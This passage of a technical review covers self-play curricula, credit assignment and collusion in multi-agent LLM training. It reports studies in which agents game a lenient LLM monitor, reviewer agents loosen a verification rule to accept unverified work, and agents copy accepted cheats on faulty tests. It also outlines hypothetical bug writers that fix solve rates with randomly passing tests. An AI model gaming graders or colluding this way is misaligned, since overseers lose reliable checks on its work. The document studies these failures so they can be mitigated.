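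In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorted R-Zero's questions into 128 clusters by meaning. The base model's questions fell into 89 clusters, but the trained questioner's fell into only 65. One cluster held 951 questions, almost all of which asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Mishra calls this narrowing *curriculum collapse*.

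One of Mishra's examples asks for the smallest positive $n$ such that $x^n + 1$ is divisible by $x^2 + x + 1$. No such $n$ exists, because the roots of $x^2 + x + 1$ are cube roots of 1, and so are all their powers, which therefore never equal $-1$. A small change to a familiar template produced an impossible question, so repetition and invalidity may be less separate than the diagnosis suggests.

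### Training the solver to reject bad questions

R-Quest, the remedy proposed by Li, Huang and colleagues, adds a check for each fault. Before the loop starts, the solver trains on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. It earns 1 point for answering correctly or for correctly rejecting an invalid question, and loses half a point for rejecting a valid one. In the loop, the solver gives nine verdicts on each new question. If more than half of the verdicts are rejections, the questioner receives a negative reward and the question is left out of the solver's training. In every round, labelled examples make up 10% of the solver's training data to keep it from drifting.

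To check for novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is the same type of exercise, the questioner earns nothing for difficulty. If a share $p$ of the batch is of one type, a question of that type passes with probability about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when $p$ is 30%.

| Version | Best mathematics average in five rounds |
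|---|---|
| R-Quest | 51.64 |
| without the novelty check | 51.02 |
| without the validity check | 50.27 |
| with a frozen validity judge | 49.93 |
| without either check (R-Zero) | 49.10 |

These differences are small, but they grew over ten rounds. R-Quest's best score, 51.92, came in the final round and was 17.32 points above R-Zero's. The version without the validity check collapsed late in the run, so a five-round experiment would have understated that check's value. The version without the novelty check declined more gently and stayed above the base model.

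The version with a frozen validity judge did slightly worse on mathematics than the version with no validity check, but better on code and general reasoning, so the mathematics result may be noise. Still, it fits what Chen and Pan found with image generators, where a frozen judge became less reliable as the writer changed.

By round ten, R-Quest's solver rejected 86% of the invalid held-out questions, whereas R-Zero's solver never rejected more than 26%. The balanced accuracy of R-Quest's solver, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%, which means it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid questions may not matter much, because the questioner can easily write more, but it could if the solver mostly rejects the hardest ones.

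R-Quest also depends on outside information, although it doesn't use a stronger model once the loop is running. GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels for the solver's first training and later judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid in every round from the fourth onward. Because the same model did both, that figure partly measures how well R-Quest learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standard. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they don't depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments of validity. In the final round, about 45% of the majority answers to valid questions were still wrong, so the solver was improving despite very noisy labels.

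### Bugs that a test suite can check

Programming tasks are easier to check because a computer can run the answer. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes coding tasks and solves them, and a program checks the results by running the code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real software. A single model with 32 billion parameters plays two roles, and training in either role updates the same weights.

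As the bug writer, the model explores a code repository, breaks some of the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. As the solver, it receives the broken code and the missing tests, and has to make the tests pass. Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs the tests to confirm that they pass on the original code, that some fail on the broken code, and that every changed file contributes to a failure. Because the original code passes the tests, each accepted bug should have at least one known fix, which is not guaranteed for R-Zero's questions.

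To stop the solver from cheating, the system also restores the original test files before it scores a repair and deletes the repository's history, where the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

### The best target for a bug writer

If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that fix a bug, the writer's reward for a valid bug is

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

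with $\alpha = 0.8$. An invalid bug earns $-1$. The reward rises as the bug gets harder, until no attempt succeeds and it drops sharply.

It looks as though the writer should aim for a solve rate barely above zero. But the system makes only $G = 8$ attempts, and if the true solve rate $p$ is tiny, all eight will probably fail. To find the best target, first notice that the formula $1-(1+\alpha)s$ already gives $-\alpha$ at $s=1$. It is wrong only at $s=0$, where it gives 1 instead of $-\alpha$. All $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the expected reward is

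$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)p-(1+\alpha)(1-p)^G.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$G(1-p)^{G-1} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = 1-G^{-1/(G-1)}.$$

For eight attempts, $p^* = 1-8^{-1/7} \approx 0.26$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Wei and colleagues put the optimum at around 0.2. The difference hardly matters, because the curve is flat near its peak. The expected reward is 0.34 at a solve rate of 20%, 0.37 at 26% and 0.31 at 35%. The number of attempts matters much more, since with 64 attempts the optimum would be about 6%.

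This flatness may help explain a surprising ablation result. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the writer only for passing the automatic checks and ignored the solve rate, the model improved almost as much. They suggest that the writer can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The best target is therefore more useful for analysing what a very capable writer might do than for explaining this run.

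### Reaching the target without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of writer that could earn the maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful. Both are theoretical.

A *dominant* challenger sets the solve rate itself, regardless of the solver's skill. Most simply, it can write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the rules require a test to give the same result on every run, the test can use a pseudo-random number computed from the text of the solver's code. If the challenger can't change the tests, it can plant the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find it. The solver then has no incentive to do anything, because it can't improve its score.

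A *tunnel-vision* challenger sets genuine tasks but varies only one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can add digits whenever the solver improves. The solve rate then stays on target, and the solver never practises anything else. The challenger could also chain together moderately difficult tasks. If the solver succeeds at each 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of $0.8^6 \approx 26\%$, which is on target.

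Over the 150 training steps of the actual run, the solver gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version of the same model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so the overall improvement is clear, but the lead at any one checkpoint is less certain.

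The problem that did occur was that the model tended to make one-line changes, which taught the solver little, when the instructions simply asked for a bug. It produced more useful bugs when told to delete large pieces of code, and mixing those deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. R-Zero's repeated polynomial problems are the closest thing to tunnel vision in these experiments, but nobody has shown that its questioner was adjusting one feature to control the difficulty.

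Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents and keeping the writer close to its initial instructions. Following this advice means deliberately keeping the writer from reaching its best strategy. In two-player games such as chess, by contrast, more self-play can keep making both sides stronger.

### Measuring difficulty with a second solver

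An older method addresses impossible tasks directly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which one learner designs environments for an agent called the protagonist. If the designer's reward depended only on the protagonist's failure, it could build a maze with no way out. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments and rewards the designer for the *regret*:

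$$\text{regret} = \text{antagonist's score} - \text{protagonist's score}.$$

The regret is zero in a maze with no exit, where both agents score zero, and in a maze so easy that both get full marks. The designer is rewarded only for environments that the antagonist handles better, which shows that the protagonist can still improve. As the protagonist masters simple environments, the designer has to produce more complex ones. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained in random environments or against a designer that was rewarded when they failed.

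Rewarding the designer for regret would also keep it from gaining anything from the test that passes at random, provided the reward uses average scores, because both agents would pass equally often. It wouldn't reliably prevent tunnel vision, since one agent might be better at long multiplication. It also gives the designer no reward for tasks that are possible but too hard for both agents. And because the designer and the antagonist are rewarded together, they could settle on environments that suit the antagonist's habits, much like the collusion between teacher and student that researchers described in backgammon.

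Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, add solvers to R-Zero. Their questioner earns a bonus when three solvers give different majority answers. Two of the solvers are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a smaller Llama model. The bonus helps when one model is consistently wrong, because another model may disagree with it. But R-Zero has no answer key, whereas PAIRED's environments show which agent succeeded. An ambiguous question could split the three models as easily as a hard one, so the bonus doesn't protect against impossible tasks as PAIRED does.

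### Which remedies have the best evidence

Most of the proposed remedies have been compared with R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows the scores each team reports. The measures differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Source | R-Zero | With remedy | Measure | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| validity and novelty checks | Li, Huang and colleagues | 34.60 | 51.92 | seven mathematics benchmarks | 10 |
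| memory of past exercises | Li, He and colleagues | 49.07 | 52.59 | seven mathematics benchmarks | 5 (R-Zero: 3) |
| human examples | Yu, Liang and colleagues | 48.2 | 50.7 | nine reasoning benchmarks | 10 short ones |
| coverage reward | Mishra | 79.60 | 81.02 | MATH-500 | 4 |
| several unlike solvers | Selvendran and Zhang | 44.35 | 45.69 | three competition-level benchmarks | 1 |
| untrained question writer | Deng and colleagues | 45.93 | 47.57 | seven mathematics benchmarks | 3 |

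The evidence for R-Quest is the strongest because its run continued well past the point where R-Zero declines, and because the test with repaired questions supports the explanation. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared the best results from the first five rounds, R-Quest led by only 2.54 points. The other gains in the table are similar, so some of those methods might also look much better, or fail, in a longer run.

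R-Diverse, the system with a memory of past exercises, translates each question into a short program and penalises programs that resemble earlier ones. A question about chickens and one about cars therefore count as similar if they require the same calculation. Li, Huang and colleagues reimplemented R-Diverse and found a smaller advantage than originally reported, with a best score of 49.82 against R-Zero's 49.10. They worked from the published description, so differences in implementation may explain some of the discrepancy with the original result.

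Yu, Liang and colleagues put up to five human examples in the questioner's prompt and also train the solver on the human questions. The examples come from a 5% sample, about 11,600 items, of a large public collection. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this system averaged 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole collection. The length and variety of its questions also stayed stable. However, the ablations don't include a solver trained only on the sampled examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better self-written questions. SPICE, which takes both questions and answers from documents, scored slightly higher than the 5% version with a smaller model (51.4 against 50.7) and slightly lower with the 8-billion-parameter one (55.4 against 56.7).

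Mishra's system, Prism, rewards the questioner for covering neglected topics. A question in a cluster that the questioner never visits earns up to six times the normal reward, and one in a heavily used cluster earns almost nothing extra. The reward for difficulty multiplies this bonus, so a question outside the target range of difficulty earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism's questioner used 107 of the 128 clusters, while R-Zero's used 65. Mishra acknowledges that this is a proxy score, since the system measures coverage with the same clusters that it rewards.

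Prism's effect on the solver is less certain. The gain on MATH-500 is about seven problems out of 500, and it depends on the size of the bonus. The solver scored 81.02% with the chosen bonus, but 78.32% with a weaker one and 78.80% with a stronger one, both below R-Zero. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run under matched conditions, yet all seven of its benchmark scores are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published. If they are the published scores, differences in training or evaluation could explain a gap this small.

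The evidence for using several dissimilar solvers is weaker still. Selvendran and Zhang tested only one round, and their solver lost 0.60 points on easier school mathematics. Their version also included a round of questioner training that the baseline lacked, so the different reward may not be the only cause of the gain.

Deng and colleagues don't train the question writer. A frozen model writes 2,000 questions per round and proposes up to five revisions of each. The system always accepts a revision that scores higher on the solver's uncertainty and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. Because the question writer's weights never change, it can't carry flaws learned in one round into the next. Their system took about half as long to train as R-Zero.

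Even without the revisions, the frozen writer scored 45.68, close to R-Zero's 45.93. That suggests training the questioner adds little, but two other results suggest it helps. Huang and colleagues report 49.93 with a trained questioner and 45.01 with an untrained one. When Yu, Liang and colleagues left their questioner untrained, the mathematics average of their larger model dropped from 71.0 to 68.0. R-Zero's narrow lead in Deng and colleagues' comparison is also harder to interpret because R-Zero had a larger pool of questions.

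A frozen writer also lets developers use a model they can't train. When Deng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write and revise the questions, the solver's average rose from 47.57 to 49.60, even though the solver still trained on its own majority answers. But their selection rule, like R-Zero's reward, favours questions that split the solver's answers, and they acknowledge that such questions may be ambiguous or badly posed rather than hard. They didn't measure how many of the selected questions were valid, and they stopped their runs after three rounds, which is when R-Zero performed best.

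## Teams of agents that share one grade

A questioner and a solver have separate rewards, so each gets some feedback on its own part, but a team of agents often gets a single score for the finished job. If three agents discuss a program and one of them submits it, a score of 80 doesn't show whether any one agent's messages helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. When the score is flawed, how developers divide it among the agents may also affect how much the team exploits the flaw.

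### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

The simplest rule gives every agent the whole team score. An agent that contributed nothing then gets the same score as the one that solved the problem, and an agent whose message did harm still gets a reward if its teammates made up for it.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that compares the team's result with the average result if one agent had acted otherwise and its teammates had done the same as before. A critic network, used only in training, estimates $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$, the total reward to expect when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in situation $s$. The advantage of agent $a$ is

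$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big),$$

where $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $\pi^a(u')$ is the probability that agent $a$ chooses action $u'$.

Suppose a reviewer runs the tests a quarter of the time and otherwise only comments on the code. Given what the reviewer's teammates did, the critic predicts a team score of 80 if the reviewer runs the tests and 60 if it only comments. The average is $0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 60 = 65$, so running the tests has an advantage of +15 and commenting has an advantage of −5. If an agent's choice makes no difference to the predicted score, its advantage is zero, however well the team scores.

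COMA was very influential, but few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). Its idea is still used to train teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. They credited the Thinker with the difference between the Solver's result with the reasoning and its result without it. In their main comparison, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the problem set MATH500 for all four models. The gains elsewhere were uneven, and on a smaller set of competition problems one model scored 45.0%, compared with 57.5% under the shared reward.

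Counterfactual credit doesn't correct a faulty score. Foerster and colleagues point out that in a simpler version of the method, anything that raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's score. This helps when the score is right, but it applies equally to exploits. The invented scaffold and model from the first section score 80 together, 48 without the new model and 49 without the new scaffold. The model's change therefore gets a credit of 32 and the scaffold's gets 31, each more than the whole 30-point gain. Once such an exploit is in place, the rule rewards each agent for continuing its part.

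### Three agents and a lenient monitor

In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 student project at Stanford University, Park tested whether the choice of rule matters when the grader is weak. Park trained teams of three agents to solve short programming problems in a group chat. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its own adapter. The grader was a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, which read the chat and the final program and gave a reward between 0 and 1. It never saw the unit tests, which Park ran separately and used only to measure quality.

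Park compared three rules. With a shared reward, every agent received the monitor's score. With counterfactual credit, the system replaced one agent's contribution with a fresh sample, had the monitor score the attempt again, and credited the agent with the difference in score. With per-agent grades, the monitor also graded each agent directly. The table gives averages over five training runs, tested on 50 new problems after 240 steps. The last column includes standard errors.

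| Training | Monitor's score | Share passing the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| team, shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| team, per-agent grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The smaller gap under counterfactual credit is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.6 standard errors below the gap under the shared reward and about four below the gap under per-agent grades. The higher pass rate is less certain, because it is only 1.5 standard errors above the pass rate under the shared reward.

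Per-agent grades only tied with the shared reward, although Park had expected them to do worst because they give each agent its own proxy to exploit. Park still concludes that developers shouldn't use grades that agents can copy, but no experiment measured copying.

The monitor scored failing programs far too high, giving them 0.61 on average, compared with 0.73 for passing ones. It gave half marks or more to a failing program on 40.5% of tasks, but less than half to a correct one on only 1.3%. It gave 0.8 to a program that was supposed to count how often a phrase occurs in a text but missed overlapping occurrences. In another case, it praised the team's discussion and peer review even though the code failed every test.

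It isn't obvious why counterfactual credit should help, since it relies on the same monitor. One possible reason is that when an agent's teammates also produce polished talk, the score stays high after the system resamples that agent's messages, so the agent gains nothing from its own polished talk. Another is that differences between scores are usually smaller than the scores themselves, so training may have changed the team less. But the team's pass rate on the training problems rose by 13 points, compared with 15 under the shared reward, which counts against the second explanation. Park also describes multiplying each agent's credit by the attempt's advantage over other attempts at the same problem. Taken literally, this would reinforce a message that made a bad attempt worse, because the credit and the advantage would both be negative and their product positive.

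Park then ran a partner swap, replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. The monitor's score changed by 0.03 or less in all three kinds of team. So the exploit didn't depend on any particular member, although the two remaining agents might have compensated for the replaced one. The teams seem to have learned what a lenient reader likes, which a single agent can also learn.

All of these results come from one pair of models and one family of tasks. Counterfactual credit also requires an extra monitor call for each agent in every attempt.

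### Why a reviewer stops checking

Agents can also learn to satisfy a score without training, from feedback they keep in memory. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed. Two agents play ten episodes. In each, both solve a task, such as checking a function for bugs, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows a reviewer to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. These logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so a reviewer that follows the rule has to reject.

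The score, however, pays 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it unseen earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. Accepting therefore pays more whenever

$$10p > 10(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac12.$$

The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and following the rule earned 1.3.

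In the first episode, the agents always rejected work without the log. After feedback that their verdict had been wrong, they wrote private notes proposing a looser reading of the rule and began to accept such work. By the sixth episode, every agent had done so at least once. Luo and colleagues call an episode *collusive* if both agents accept work without the log, and 65.0% of all episodes were collusive.

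Both agents exploit the same flaw, but despite the name, this isn't mutual exploitation in the strict sense. The team earns 10 points for each correct verdict, so neither of the two verdicts changes what the other is worth, and the interaction in the score is zero.

### Penalising harm or rewarding evidence

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further $\lambda$. The average rewards without the log are

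$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p.$$

Accepting still pays more as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty needed to make rejecting worthwhile grows as the agents become more reliable. It has to exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$, and 196 at $p = 0.99$. Developers would also have to know $p$, which varies between tasks and changes during training. With a very large penalty, rare mistakes would dominate the training signal.

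PROVE avoids the problem by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict. A program checks whether the complete log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| log arrived, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| no log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for any value of $p$. But a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy.

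Verdicts are only a small fraction of the calls to the model, so PROVE also rewards the other calls, each according to the outcome it influences. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, and a message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts. The calls that solve the agent's own task get +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. When Luo and colleagues left out this task reward, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8% instead of 86.7%, and 25.0% of episodes were collusive instead of 8.3%.

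After twelve rounds, the full method had reduced collusive episodes from 65.0% to 1.0% on ten held-out sequences of tasks. Task success was 86.5%, compared with 87.0% before. When the log arrived, the agents accepted 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject. They still received feedback that most of their rejections were wrong, but they responded with a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time instead of 78%. After writing such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time instead of 72%.

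A partner swap gave the result that the zero interaction suggested. A trained agent with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. An untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts with a trained partner and 72.5% with another untrained one. The habit depends on each agent's own training, so developers can benefit without training every agent in a team.

The effect was weaker where messages were long enough to carry the log. There, the share of verdicts that accepted work without a complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33.0%, partly because the check requires an exact copy and some logs arrived in a different format. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, so it would be harder to apply if deciding whether the evidence is good enough took judgment.

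### Replacing one of the two agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) swapped partners in a version of the same game, with three models and no training. Once a pair had begun to accept each other's unverified work, Cahyono erased one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer.

When the reward also stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so no episode was collusive. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model, which a tester who looked only at the pair would have missed. When the reward continued, the pairs often went back to accepting each other's work. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, this happened within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

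Two interventions ended the collusion in every case for all three models: erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped, and lifting the message limit so that complete logs could get through. With the limit lifted, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Much of the problem therefore came from a rule that agents could satisfy only by rejecting everything.

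### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up an exploit from a teammate's work that the grader has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. All the models had fixed weights, so any change in behaviour came from text in the agents' context.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer for a particular test input, and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared file with their teammates' latest programs, each marked as accepted or rejected by the tests. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared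 with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the system allows it. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the file's description of it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Approval therefore encourages cheating, but seeing a method can be enough without it. Explaining the grader also had a large effect. When told that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither that explanation nor earlier work to look at.

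The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only while the agent kept its context. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem no agent cheated, so the spread depends on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it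 saw an accepted cheat.

These tasks put unusual pressure on the agents because no honest program could pass. Even so, the gap between 7% and 94% shows that testing a model alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Warnings also work better before a cheat has been marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

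### Pairing agents from separate training runs

In the team experiments above, the replacement partners were untrained models or agents without memories. *Cross-play* in the full sense pairs agents from independent training runs of the same method, as Lanctot and colleagues did with laser tag. If $J(i,j)$ is the score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$, the loss over $S$ runs is

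$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(i,i) \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(i,j).$$

The first term is the average *self-play* score, with partners who trained together, and the second is the average cross-play score.

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Agents that train together can invent arbitrary conventions, such as a colour hint that means "discard your first card". A partner from another training run may read the same hint as "play your second card".

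*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score its value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but separate runs settle on different ones, so strangers match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both can identify without agreeing on it beforehand.

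The Other-Play method trains each agent with partners that see a randomly relabelled version of the game. In Hanabi this means shuffling the colours, so a convention that gives blue a special meaning no longer works. A leading self-play method of the time scored 23.97 with its own partner and 2.52 in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners from separate training runs. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 with a further training aid. Twenty human players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

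By 2026, some methods produced agents that could play with agents from other runs with almost no loss. One of these methods, high-entropy training, adds a strong reward for acting unpredictably. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves for a simplified case that if this reward is large enough, every run ends in the same joint policy. But *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) found in two-player Hanabi that agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that an agent can play with anyone else.

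| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| high-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy training loses only 0.05 points between runs, but its score falls by more than half with the bots trained on human games. The network in the last row had an advantage with the convention-following bot because GPT-6 Astra had received a description of the bot's conventions.

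Changing the code doesn't necessarily make the test harder. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 11 working versions of Other-Play for another card game, Yokai, with different network designs and training settings. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85. The versions may have remained compatible because they all had the same training objective.

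### What cross-play can reveal about a faulty grader

In Hanabi the score is the goal itself, so a drop in cross-play shows that partners rely on a private convention, not that they have exploited a mistake in the grader. With a flawed grader, a large drop would show that the gain depends on the pairing, which is the third condition for mutual exploitation. CycleGAN's translators would probably show such a drop if paired across runs, because one run's photograph generator would not have been trained to decode the faint texture in another run's maps.

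A small drop is harder to interpret. Separate runs train against the same grader, so they can all find the same flaw in it without any agreement, just as they can all find the 0.9 lever. Training for good cross-play may therefore remove private codes but leave these shared exploits in place.

Park's teams with per-agent grades may be an example. Their gap varied little between the five runs, as though each team had found the same weakness in the monitor. If Park mixed agents from different runs, the monitor's score would probably stay near 0.73, so the teams would look robust in cross-play. Running the unit tests on the mixed teams' programs would show whether about half of the programs still fail.

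## Generators and discriminators with opposed rewards

The agents in a team all gain when their joint work fools the grader. In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, the grader is a second network that loses whenever the first one fools it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* in 2014 and used it to produce images. Training can still go wrong, but for different reasons than in a team.

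### The game

The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$ and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the real data. Both train on one value function:

$$V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Training updates the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

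For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated images. If the generator matches the real data exactly, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and neither network can improve. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if the discriminator is always at its best and each update acts directly on the distribution of images. Real training adjusts the weights of two networks in small steps, and they acknowledge that their proofs don't cover this.

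### Mode collapse

Real data usually contain many kinds of image, which researchers call *modes*. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only a few of them.

Suppose half of the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the generator makes only dogs, all perfectly realistic. The best discriminator then gives a dog a probability of $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$ of being real and a cat a probability of 1. The generator can do better against this discriminator by switching to cats. Once the discriminator adapts, the two probabilities swap, and the generator does better by going back to dogs.

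*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes such a cycle in a small experiment. The real data were points in eight clusters around a circle. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output in one cluster at a time and kept moving from cluster to cluster, never covering all eight at once.

Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the highest-scoring image, so it gains nothing from variety. Collapse hurts the generator only after the discriminator has responded. The generator tries to lower $V$, which against the best discriminator is −1.39 if the generator makes both animals equally often and −0.95 if it makes only dogs. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains collapse by the order in which the networks are optimized. Designers want the generator that does best against the strongest discriminator, but updating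 both networks together often produces the generator that does best against the current discriminator. The tutorial adds that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog, is common.

### Two sensible updates that spiral outward

The tutorial also reduces the conflict to a game with two numbers and the value $V = xy$. One player changes $x$ to lower $V$, and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. With a step size of $\eta$, the updates are

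$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Each update makes sense alone. If $y$ stays put, the first lowers $V$ by $\eta y^2$, and if $x$ stays put, the second raises it by $\eta x^2$. When both players move at once, the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = x^2 - 2\eta xy + \eta^2 y^2 + y^2 + 2\eta xy + \eta^2 x^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The middle terms cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance itself grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ in 100 steps, while the pair circles the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair follows a circle.

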